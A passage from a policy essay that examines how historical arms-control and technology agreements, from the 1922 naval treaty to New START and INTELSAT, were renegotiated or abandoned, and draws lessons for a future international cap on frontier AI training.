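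Fearon's warning about missing cases applies here too, since governments that expected a large shift in power may never have signed a treaty. The parties to the treaties in these datasets therefore probably expected the balance of power to stay fairly steady. The United States and China could not count on a steady balance if they signed a cap on frontier AI training.

I would still use the investment results to decide what to monitor. They suggest that a party that has grown stronger and built up complaints is the most likely to leave, and that it may do so before getting a serious offer of new terms. The parties to an AI treaty could record each party's complaints about the treaty's burdens and its stock of chips from the first year, and open talks when both are rising for the same party.

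## Learning from arms agreements that were reopened

Statistics on many treaties can show that exits tend to follow power shifts, but not why a particular government decided to leave. Individual cases help more with that. Useful questions about each case are what balance of power the terms reflected, what changed afterwards, who wanted a revision, and whether the shift in power caused the demand or only provided an opportunity to make it. The last question is the hardest, because a government that wants to leave for other reasons can nearly always point to a changed balance. A rough test is whether it would probably have acted the same way if the balance had not changed.

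### The Washington bargain of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all planned larger fleets. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had, and hold their fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3, with Japan as the 3. The Japanese navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage because its planners doubted that the proposed 60% would be enough to win the battle they expected to fight in the Pacific if war came.

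According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, an association of naval professionals, Japan accepted 60% in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. An American fleet that crossed the ocean without forward bases would arrive weaker, so the freeze partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet. Japan also kept the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap. American code-breakers were reading Japanese telegrams during the talks, and these confirmed press reports of what Tokyo would accept.

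The United States, Britain and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, together with France and Italy. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons of capital ships each, a third of the American limit.

The 60% ratio reflected the fleets of 1921 far better than the economies behind them. The American economy was several times the size of Japan's, so in an open race the United States could have built many more than five ships for every three. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of the Japanese delegation, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits could work in Japan's favour because they would also shrink the American fleet. The article *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats the same ratio as an advantage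 that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan. Both descriptions are fair, because the ratio was worse for Japan than equality but better than what it could expect from a race.

The treaty also covered warships that its parties built for or transferred to other countries. Article XV stopped shipyards in the five countries from building oversized warships for non-parties, and Article XVIII forbade the parties to give or sell any warship to a foreign navy. An AI treaty could similarly forbid its parties to build large clusters for customers in states that have not joined.

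### The revision of 1930

Article XXI of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty offered two ways to revisit the terms. Any party could call a conference if it believed that a change of circumstances had materially affected its security at sea, though the terms would change only by mutual agreement. The United States also had to arrange a conference on technical and scientific developments as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. The treaty entered into force on 17 August 1923, so this review was due in the second half of 1931.

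The trouble started earlier and came mostly from gaps in the treaty's limits, not from new inventions. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, but it did not cap their number, so navies built cruisers right up to the size limit. It defined aircraft carriers as ships above 10,000 tons, and Japan designed a smaller one that fell outside the definition. AI developers would have the same reason to train models just below a cap on FLOP. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruisers and other smaller ships, but it broke up after American and British delegates quarrelled.

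When the powers met again in London in January 1930, the stock-market crash had made savings on warships more attractive. The conference also took over the technical review due the following year. Admiral Katō Kanji, the Japanese navy's chief of staff and a fierce opponent of the 1922 ratio, insisted on 70% this time. US Senator David Reed and Japanese Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out a compromise in private. The 1930 limits below come from NavWeaps' copy of the treaty, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

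| Type of ship | Treaty | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
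| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The 1930 treaty allowed Japan 367,050 tons across four types of ship and the United States 526,200, a ratio of 69.75%. That was almost exactly what the Japanese navy had asked for. Japan got only 60% in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides valued most, but Article 18 delayed the last three American ones. So Japan would have about 72% of the American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935, and its share would fall to 60% only in 1938.

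Japan therefore improved its position by negotiation eight years after signing the 1922 treaty, without threatening to leave it. This was possible partly because the gains were in types of ship whose total tonnage the treaty had not limited, so the United States did not have to give up anything it had already won.

France and Italy did not accept the new limits on smaller ships. Under Article 21, each of the other three countries could raise its own tonnage if it thought shipbuilding by a country outside the limits endangered it, and the remaining two could then raise theirs in proportion. The limits could therefore loosen in response to such building without anyone having to leave the treaty.

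### Japan's notice and the end of the limits

Most of the 1930 London Naval Treaty was due to expire on 31 December 1936. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty would continue after that date unless a party gave two years' notice to end it. Under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, notice from one party would end it for all five.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, confirmed that the American government received it that day. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mistakenly places the notice at the end of a 24-year period. The notice came less than 13 years after signature, and the treaty was in force for 13 years and four months. A drafter who relied on the 24-year figure would greatly overestimate how long such limits lasted.

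In the note accompanying the notice, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system altogether. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. American diplomats accepted that Japan was within its rights to give notice. A State Department telegram from the same month identified Japan's illegal conduct as its violation of the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922 on China.

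The powers met again in London in December 1935. Japan asked for a "common upper limit", meaning equal fleets, and its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936 when the United States and Britain refused. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan. Its preamble, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, still mentions limits and the exchange of information, but the treaty had no ratios between fleets. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building, the treaty's members raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

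### Domestic politics or relative strength

Japan plausibly left because its relative position had improved. American output in 1934 was still well below its 1929 level, while Japan's had recovered. The United States had also built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so the actual balance was better for Japan than the treaty ratio. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Japanese naval policy rested on the belief that the Americans would never build up to their limits.

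Japan's naval position was about to weaken. In 1934 President Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships, and Japan's share of heavy cruisers was due to fall after 1935. A state that expects its position to worsen has a reason to act early. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) concludes that rejecting arms control was strategically rational for the Japanese navy as an institution.

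It was much less obviously rational for Japan. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had argued in 1930 that the country could not win an arms race, and by the end of 1934 its finances were strained. Grew noted that the army and navy would take about 47% of the next budget, and that the national debt would soon nearly equal a year's national income. He could not see how Japan would pay for a fleet as large as the American one, so he predicted that Japan would under no circumstances invite a naval race and would seek a compromise once the United States had built up to its limits.

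Grew's arithmetic was correct, but his prediction was wrong. It assumed that somebody in Tokyo could act on the arithmetic, even though Grew knew that the Japanese military could override the cabinet. In the same dispatch, he reported rumours that young officers were plotting to kill ministers.

*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces a struggle inside the Japanese navy between the ministry, which supported limits, and the general staff, which increasingly opposed them. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty accepted. Six weeks after winning the last vote on it, he was shot, and he later died of his wounds. Katō Kanji's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after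 the London conference and the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931, and tried to regain it from mid-1933.

Fatton combines the two explanations. The navy did its job by warning that the limits endangered the country, but in a healthy political system the government would have weighed that warning against diplomacy. Flaws in civil-military relations dating from the nineteenth century gave the navy too much influence. In his book, Fatton adds that the navy used this influence to convince policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile.

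National status also mattered, since Japan demanded equality and not just a few more cruisers. Oh (2025) asks why Japan accepted an inferior ratio throughout the 1920s, when it suffered worse humiliations than it did later, such as the 1924 American law excluding Japanese immigrants. He argues that civilian and military leaders accepted the trade-off because they shared an idea of Japan's standing among civilised nations. By the early 1930s Japan had reversed that policy.

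The best evidence that domestic politics explains Japan's withdrawal comes from comparing 1930 with 1934. The naval balance changed fairly little in those four years, yet one Japanese government signed a treaty and a later one gave notice. The biggest change was in who made the decision. The balance does help explain the timing, because the United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, which made leaving look less harmful to Japan than it was. The seizure of Manchuria complicates this explanation, since it made conflict with the United States more likely and any inferior ratio more dangerous. But the army had acted there without the cabinet's approval, so this too was partly a failure of civilian control.

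The agreement had also become less valuable to everyone. In the 1920s governments believed that cutting military spending would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s they had found that spending borrowed money, even on warships, could revive an economy. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, American and British leaders also no longer thought the limits essential, and sent less senior delegates than they had in 1930. A cap on AI could lose value in a similar way if governments came to depend on building data centres for growth.

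Japan resented the fleet ratio set by the naval treaty, but after leaving it got a far worse ratio in the arms race. In 1941 its naval planners estimated that their fleet, then about 70% the size of the American one, would fall to around 30% by 1944.

### Conventional forces in Europe

The naval limits ended after one country's politics changed, whereas the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) ran into trouble because the Warsaw Pact, one of the two groups it balanced, dissolved. In November 1990, 16 members of NATO and six of the Warsaw Pact agreed on equal limits for the two groups between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains. Each group could have 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Further limits applied to the "flanks" in the north and south, to stop the Soviet Union from moving forces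 to the borders of Norway or Turkey after withdrawing them from central Europe.

The treaty applied only west of the Urals, and before signing it, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the mountains. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise move chips out of the regulated area before the rules took effect, which is one more reason to count the chips early.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had entered into force. In May 1992 the successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves, and Russia got 6,400 of the 13,150 tanks. This gave each successor state its own limits, but the treaty still set equal totals for two groups, one of which was no longer an alliance. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their weapons still counted towards the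 eastern group's total.

Russia, the state that had lost power, asked for the first revision. The flank limits now covered a large part of its remaining territory, including the North Caucasus, where it went to war in Chechnya in December 1994. Russia exceeded the limits when they took full effect in November 1995. In May 1996 the parties shrank the flank zone. Within the zone's old boundaries, Russia's allowance would rise from 1,300 to 1,800 tanks and from 1,380 to 3,700 armoured combat vehicles by 1999. The parties changed the terms to accommodate the breach because they wanted to keep the inspections and the overall ceilings.

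Russia won a concession in 1996 because the treaty had become less valuable to it and the other parties gave up little by agreeing. Its alternatives were poor, so the case does not fit the simple bargaining model, in which the state whose alternatives have improved gets the concession.

The second, more ambitious revision was an adapted treaty, signed in November 1999, that replaced the group limits with limits for each state and each territory. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia kept the promises it had made at the same Istanbul summit to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia regarded ratification and the withdrawals as separate matters. Four former Soviet states were the only parties to ratify the adapted treaty, and it never entered into force.

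The original treaty therefore stayed in force while alliances kept changing. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had refused to be treated as successors of the Soviet Union and were never parties to the treaty. When they joined NATO in 2004, the alliance gained territory next to Russia where the treaty set no limits. The three states could not easily have joined the treaty, because its original text had no provision for new members.

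Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007. Its economy had grown by about 7% a year since 1999, so it could afford larger forces, and it had become more hostile to the West. In *Arms Control* (2021), a paper for the American think tank CSBA, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman dates this change to the years after 2003, when the Iraq war and the popular uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine convinced President Putin that Washington wanted to change his government too. Edelman concedes that Russia's complaints about the treaty had some basis, but thinks Moscow preferred having a grievance to settling it. He also points out that the treaty had no provision for suspension.

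That judgment comes from one side of the dispute. A Russian official could answer that Russia had ratified the revised terms and the NATO members had not. Either way, linking the revision to Georgia and Moldova made it much harder to complete. An AI treaty would face the same danger if its parties made a needed update depend on settling a dispute over, say, Taiwan.

NATO members kept giving Russia data on their forces under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe until November 2011. Russia completed its formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale war against Ukraine, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty. By then its limits no longer affected what either side did.

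The collapse of one bloc caused the revisions of 1996 and 1999, since the old terms described an alliance that no longer existed. Russia's recovery was only one of several causes of the 2007 suspension. An AI treaty would be safer if it assigned limits to individual states from the start and specified what happens to a state's allowance if that state splits up or changes sides.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

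In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles. Each remained vulnerable, so neither could attack without expecting destruction in return. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site.

By the late 1990s, the Soviet Union was gone and smaller states were developing missiles. In August 1998 North Korea tested its Taepodong-1, shortly after an American commission had warned about such programmes. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence, but the talks failed. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Finke quotes Bush's explanation that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state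 missile attacks".

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty fits the bargaining model best. The United States, which had gained relative power, asked for new terms, did not get them, and left. But it was motivated mainly by concern about countries that had never been parties. The shift in power between the parties mattered because it let the United States leave with few consequences. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, and within six months he signed another treaty with Bush that cut both countries' deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The United States could hardly have expected such a mild response from the Soviet Union in 1972.

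The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty may have done some of its harm years later. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a glider designed to evade missile defences, as Russia's response to the withdrawal. He had other reasons to build them, and governments tend to describe their weapons as a response to someone else's. Still, a state considering leaving an AI treaty could misjudge the consequences if it looked only at the first year.

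### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended in August 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres. There was also a growing threat from China, which had never joined the treaty and was building large numbers of missiles in the forbidden range. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

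These two reasons call for different remedies. Better verification or a firmer response might have stopped a breach, but neither would have limited China.

The order of events in Edelman's account suggests that the two were connected. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, complained about the treaty to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, in 2005, years before the alleged breach. Rumsfeld joked that the United States would follow Russia out, but that Russia had to go first because the Americans had already abandoned the ABM Treaty. In 2007 Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor that Russia wanted missiles of the banned type in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the ban, but none did. Russia apparently decided to develop the banned missiles around 2008.

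If this explanation is right, Russia wanted to escape the treaty's limits because countries outside it were building up their missile forces, and it cheated rather than withdraw because it did not want to be blamed for leaving. But the explanation is incomplete. Western officials believed Russia had placed some 9M729 units west of the Urals, where they threatened Europe and were of no use against China.

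The breach alone would have been reason enough for the United States to leave. Edelman reports the official argument that it made no sense to stay in an agreement that bound two countries when only one of them kept it. He also mentions that the banned missiles, with conventional warheads, could help deter an attack. Later American actions suggest that China influenced the decision too. The United States tested a formerly banned type of missile within three weeks of leaving. In April 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, which is within range of the Chinese coast and far from Russia.

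An AI treaty between the United States and China could come under the same double pressure. If a third country built a large cluster, either party might want to exceed the cap. Both parties should prefer that it ask for a higher cap rather than cheat or leave openly.

### New START

The growth of China's forces also affected the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. New START, which entered into force in February 2011, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so the real totals could be higher. The treaty reflected a rough equality between the two countries at a time when China's arsenal was several times smaller than either of theirs.

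The treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended once, for up to five years. President Biden agreed to the full five years, without conditions, just before it would have expired in February 2021. Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell complained that Biden had given away leverage over Russian weapons the treaty did not cover. Some experts had preferred a shorter extension tied to new talks. In hindsight the critics had a point about leverage, but without the extension the limits would have ended five years earlier.

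Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia alleged that the United States was not complying, and Putin linked the decision to American support for Ukraine. He promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The nuclear balance between the two countries had hardly changed, so a power shift does not explain the suspension.

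The growth of China's arsenal helps explain why no successor was ready. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. American officials increasingly wanted China in any new agreement, since a limit designed for one rival may be too low for two. China refused because its arsenal was still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

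In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without such an agreement. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would not exceed the old limits as long as the United States did not. Such a promise is easy to withdraw and hard to check, because there had been no inspections since 2020 and Russia had stopped exchanging data under the treaty after suspending its participation in 2023.

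### The landmine ban

More than 160 states belonged to the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. The 2025 withdrawals from it are unusual because no party had demanded new terms and power had not shifted among the members. Lippert classes the convention with agreements that aim to reduce the human cost of war rather than set a balance between rivals, though he notes that such agreements can still affect a country's defences.

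Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in the spring of 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines widely in Ukraine. They gave notice that summer, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines to comply.

The chance that these countries would have to fight on their own soil had risen, which made a cheap defensive weapon more valuable to them. Russia's relative strength is a poor explanation for their withdrawal, since its army had suffered enormous losses in Ukraine and Finland had become safer in one respect by joining NATO in 2023. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so even a shared threat did not determine whether a country left.

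The convention still has nearly all its members after five departures, but the countries that left were among those most likely to need mines. An AI treaty could also lose the members most likely to need what it restricts. If a hostile non-party used AI for cyberattacks, neighbouring members might leave to build stronger defences, even if every other member had kept the rules.

### Comparing the cases

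| Agreement | Balance in the terms | What changed | Who wanted revision | Role of the power shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | The fleets of 1921, with Japan at 60% of the US | The military gained control of Japanese policy | Japan | Mostly the occasion |
| CFE, 1990 | Equality between two blocs | One bloc dissolved, and Russia later recovered | Russia | Cause of the revisions in 1996 and 1999, one cause of the suspension |
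| ABM, 1972 | Two superpowers, each vulnerable to the other | The Soviet Union collapsed, and outsiders built missiles | United States | Made exit cheap |
| INF, 1987 | No missiles of this range on either side | China and others built them, and Russia allegedly cheated | Russia first, then the United States | Growth outside the treaty was a cause, and the alleged breach was a separate one |
| New START, 2010 | Rough equality between the US and Russia | War in Ukraine and China's build-up | Russia suspended, and the US wanted China included | Little role in the suspension, some in the lack of a successor |
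| Landmine ban, 1997 | None | Russia invaded Ukraine | Five of Russia's neighbours, by leaving | None among the parties |

In four of the six cases in the table, much of the motive for reopening the agreement came from states outside it. The bargaining model is based mainly on the parties' strength relative to one another, so it would not have accounted for much of this. It can include outsiders if we treat their growth as changing what each party gains by staying in the treaty. For drafters of an AI treaty, this means tracking the chips and models of non-members as carefully as those of members.

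We cannot tell from these cases how often a power shift breaks a treaty, because they were chosen for how they ended. Suppose 20 treaties each face a large power shift and six fail. Someone who studies only those six will find a shift before every failure and may conclude that power shifts break treaties, even though the other 14 survived. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a historian who knows that a treaty failed will look for the change that caused the failure.

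Agreements that have lasted are easy to find. In 1817 the United States and Britain limited their warships on the Great Lakes to a few small vessels each. The United States has since grown from a minor power into the strongest in the world, and the agreement is still in force after several adjustments. It probably lasted because warships on the lakes stopped mattering, which is unlikely to happen with AI. Finke surveyed agreements without selecting ones that had failed, and found that no party had left the treaty banning nuclear weapons or the two agreements that protect the ozone layer.

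He found none that had left the Biological Weapons Convention either, though any of its 189 parties could leave with three months' notice. None left during the Soviet collapse or the rise of China, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. A government that left would practically announce that it wanted germ weapons. Because the convention has no inspections, that government can stay in and build them secretly. An AI cap with strict inspections would remove that option, so it might lose more members than the Biological Weapons Convention and still restrain the remaining ones better.

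## Learning from technology agreements that were reopened

In most of the arms cases, the main parties could already build the weapons and argued about how many each could have. Other agreements cover a technology that only a few states have, which is closer to the situation with frontier AI. Under the bargaining model, such an agreement is likely to change once more states acquire the technology. That happened in some of the cases below, but governments also rewrote terms for quite different reasons.

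### INTELSAT and the American majority

In 1964 the United States was the only Western country that could put a communications satellite into orbit, so other Western countries needed American rockets to launch one. Congress had set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a worldwide system. The Americans needed foreign partners for this, because a satellite call requires a ground station at each end and foreign telephone authorities controlled the foreign ends.

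That August, governments opened interim agreements for signature, creating the organisation that became INTELSAT. Each member's votes matched its share of the costs. The annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave COMSAT 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Later members could together receive at most 17%, taken proportionally from existing members, so new admissions could not reduce the American share below about 50.6%.

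COMSAT had a majority and could settle routine questions by itself, but important decisions needed its votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members. The Western European members held 30.5 points at the start, and Australia, Canada and Japan held the remaining 8.5. A united Western Europe could therefore block an important decision. For the budgets, contracts and launches of the first global system, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days, so the United States could then go ahead with only Australia, Canada and Japan.

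In return, the other members got a promise of new terms. The interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and then a conference, with the aim of having a new agreement in force a year later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes this promise as the concession that secured a quick deal favouring the United States. But the interim terms stayed in force until a replacement took effect, so delay suited the Americans. The talks took 27 months, according to the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Washburn led the American delegation in the later stages.

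The table compares the interim terms with the permanent ones, which appear in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981).

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, in force February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0%, with a floor of about 50.6% | Based on use of the satellites, at most 40% |
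| Important decisions | COMSAT plus 12.5 points | Two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Could the US block alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT for six years, then INTELSAT's own staff |
| Separate international systems | Not foreseen | Allowed after consultation |

The bargaining model does not explain these concessions well. Europe's own rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit, so the Europeans could do little without American help. The United States could also have kept the interim terms by withholding its support, since the new agreement needed the approval of members holding two thirds of the shares. Washburn recalled that COMSAT's managers saw change as inevitable in an organisation that grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks. He was praising his own side fourteen years later, but the explanation is plausible. A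 worldwide telephone system becomes more valuable with every country that joins, and few governments wanted to join an American company's project permanently.

Washburn also said that the United States had wanted a single system and had to accept regional ones. Under Article XIV(d), a member planning a separate international system had to consult INTELSAT about whether it would cause "significant economic harm". After long arguments about sanctions, the negotiators agreed that INTELSAT's findings would only be recommendations.

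The United States still had its rockets, and it set conditions on their use. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, written in January 1971, told COMSAT's president that the United States would promise in advance to launch a European regional satellite only if two thirds of INTELSAT's members approved it. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the United States objected. He also hoped that Europe would give up its own launcher and put the money into the American space programme. In 1974 and 1975 the United States launched two Franco-German satellites on condition that they carried no commercial traffic. That condition strengthened the case for a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979.

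Some of the rivals that changed INTELSAT most were American. The US government began encouraging private competitors in the mid-1980s, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. One competitor, PanAmSat, started launching satellites in 1988. The weak consultation rule, originally a concession to Europe, now helped the United States because it left INTELSAT unable to stop PanAmSat. For telephone calls, INTELSAT's main competition was fibre-optic cables, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications*.

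By 1996 COMSAT's investment share had fallen to 19%, which was still the largest, according to GAO. INTELSAT's managers concluded that an organisation run by governments decided too slowly to compete, and in July 2001 INTELSAT transferred its satellites to a private company. Lipscy includes INTELSAT among his cases, and his theory about institutions with rivals fits these later changes better than the concessions of 1971, when INTELSAT had almost no rivals.

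### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not breach that treaty, but it showed exporters how easily a buyer could turn civilian equipment to military use.

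Seven nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. Members adopt the guidelines by consensus, not by treaty, and apply them through their own export laws. In 1992, after inspectors had found how much equipment Iraq had bought for its secret weapons programme, the group tightened the guidelines. Members would now sell reactors and nuclear fuel to a state other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if it opened *all* its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India could not accept this rule without exposing its weapons programme.

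On 6 September 2008 the group, which then had 45 members, exempted India from this rule. India had promised to put 14 of its 22 existing or planned reactors under inspection, continue its pause on nuclear tests and tighten its export controls. It did not open its weapons or the other eight reactors to inspection.

India's rise is one explanation. Its economy had grown by about 8% a year since 2003, and it could design and build its own reactors. But India still needed the suppliers because it had too little uranium of its own, and in 2008 the shortage kept many of its reactors well below full output. If only its alternatives in nuclear power had mattered, India should have been the side making concessions.

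American strategy explains more. In 2005 President Bush's administration said it wanted to help India become a major world power, and many of its officials saw India as a counterweight to China. Washington changed its law in 2006 and then pressed the group's reluctant members. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until the last days. Commercial interest also helped, since Russia and France wanted to sell reactors and India told the United States it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American ones. American companies had built none of these by the end of 2025, partly because a law India passed in 2010, two years after the group's decision, exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

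Pakistan, like India, had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in the same month of 1998. But when Pakistan asked for a deal similar to India's, the United States refused. Pakistan's economy was much smaller, it was a close partner of China, and its best-known nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold bomb technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Being able to build a bomb was evidently not enough to win an exemption. India's growth mattered mostly because it made India a more attractive ally and customer.

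The exemption also weakened the rule for others. China later agreed to supply Pakistan with two more reactors, arguing that an older contract covered them, but other members disagreed. Since 2016 China has opposed India's application to join the group, where consensus gives every member a veto.

### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which ran the West's Cold War export controls, started work in Paris in 1950. Its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. COCOM rested on an informal understanding, not a treaty, and had 17 members when it closed on 31 March 1994.

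Governments agreed on a successor to CoCom in the Dutch town of Wassenaar in December 1995. The Wassenaar Arrangement began with 33 members, including Russia. Members also keep common export-control lists, but each decides for itself what to sell, and none can veto another's exports. They tell each other about some sales and refusals, often only afterwards.

The end of the Cold War and the spread of technology overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to this change, though the order of events helps. In July 1989, four months before the Berlin Wall opened, and over the Defense Department's objections, the US Commerce Department exempted a common type of business computer from its licence rules because companies outside COCOM, such as those in Taiwan, already sold comparable machines. Relations with Moscow had been improving for several years, which probably made the decision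 easier. In June 1990, COCOM's members dropped about a quarter of the categories on their industrial list. By then Eastern Europe had new governments, so both causes contributed.

The end of the Soviet threat explains the loss of the COCOM veto much better than the spread of technology does. US allies had let Washington block their exports because they feared the Soviet Union, and after 1991 they saw no reason to continue, although the US government wanted a strong successor to COCOM aimed at countries such as Iran and North Korea. Even as technology spread, members could have kept the veto for goods that only they made.

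Wassenaar's members include the countries that make nearly all of the most advanced chipmaking machines, but the Arrangement did not stop sales of those machines to China. The United States had to persuade Japan and the Netherlands separately, and both announced new restrictions in 2023. Even with a near-monopoly on the technology, the members did not bring back a common veto while they disagreed about the threat.

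### The seabed-mining rules of 1994

In the 1970s companies from the United States, Western Europe, Canada and Japan were testing ways to collect lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the deep ocean floor. In 1978 one group of companies raised about 800 tonnes from a depth of roughly five kilometres. Developing countries could not collect the rock themselves, but they wanted a share of the proceeds, and they had a majority at the conference that wrote the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

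The 1982 convention gave them a good deal of control. An International Seabed Authority would license mining and limit production. It would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms if it could not buy the equipment elsewhere. A later review conference could change the system by a three-quarters majority, and the change would bind even states that had voted against it.

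The United States voted against the convention. Britain and West Germany refused to sign it, while France and Japan signed but did not ratify. These states had an alternative to joining. The United States had passed its own seabed-mining law in 1980, and in 1984 it agreed with seven other industrial countries not to license overlapping sites. But a bank might hesitate to finance a mine whose legal title most of the world disputed.

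The convention received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993, which meant it would enter into force a year later. Nearly all of the sixty were developing countries, and they faced the prospect of paying for the Authority without the richest states. The UN secretary-general had been holding informal talks since 1990. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly voted 121 to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt an agreement that rewrote the mining rules.

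The new rules removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits, and the review conference's power to impose changes. The Enterprise would have to start with joint ventures. The Authority's council has four members elected from among the largest investors in seabed mining, and any three of them can block an important decision. The United States would have a guaranteed seat if it joined. Any state that later ratified the convention automatically accepted the new rules.

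The industrial states won these terms by refusing to join the convention, not by gaining technology. If anything, their technological lead had shrunk, because India, China and South Korea were also exploring the seabed by 1994. The convention had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade bans to punish states that stayed out.

Low metal prices also help explain why the developing countries reopened the terms. Those prices had pushed commercial mining decades into the future, so the countries gave up income that nobody expected to see soon. The refusal gave them a reason to renegotiate, but they would probably have fought much harder if mines had already been earning billions.

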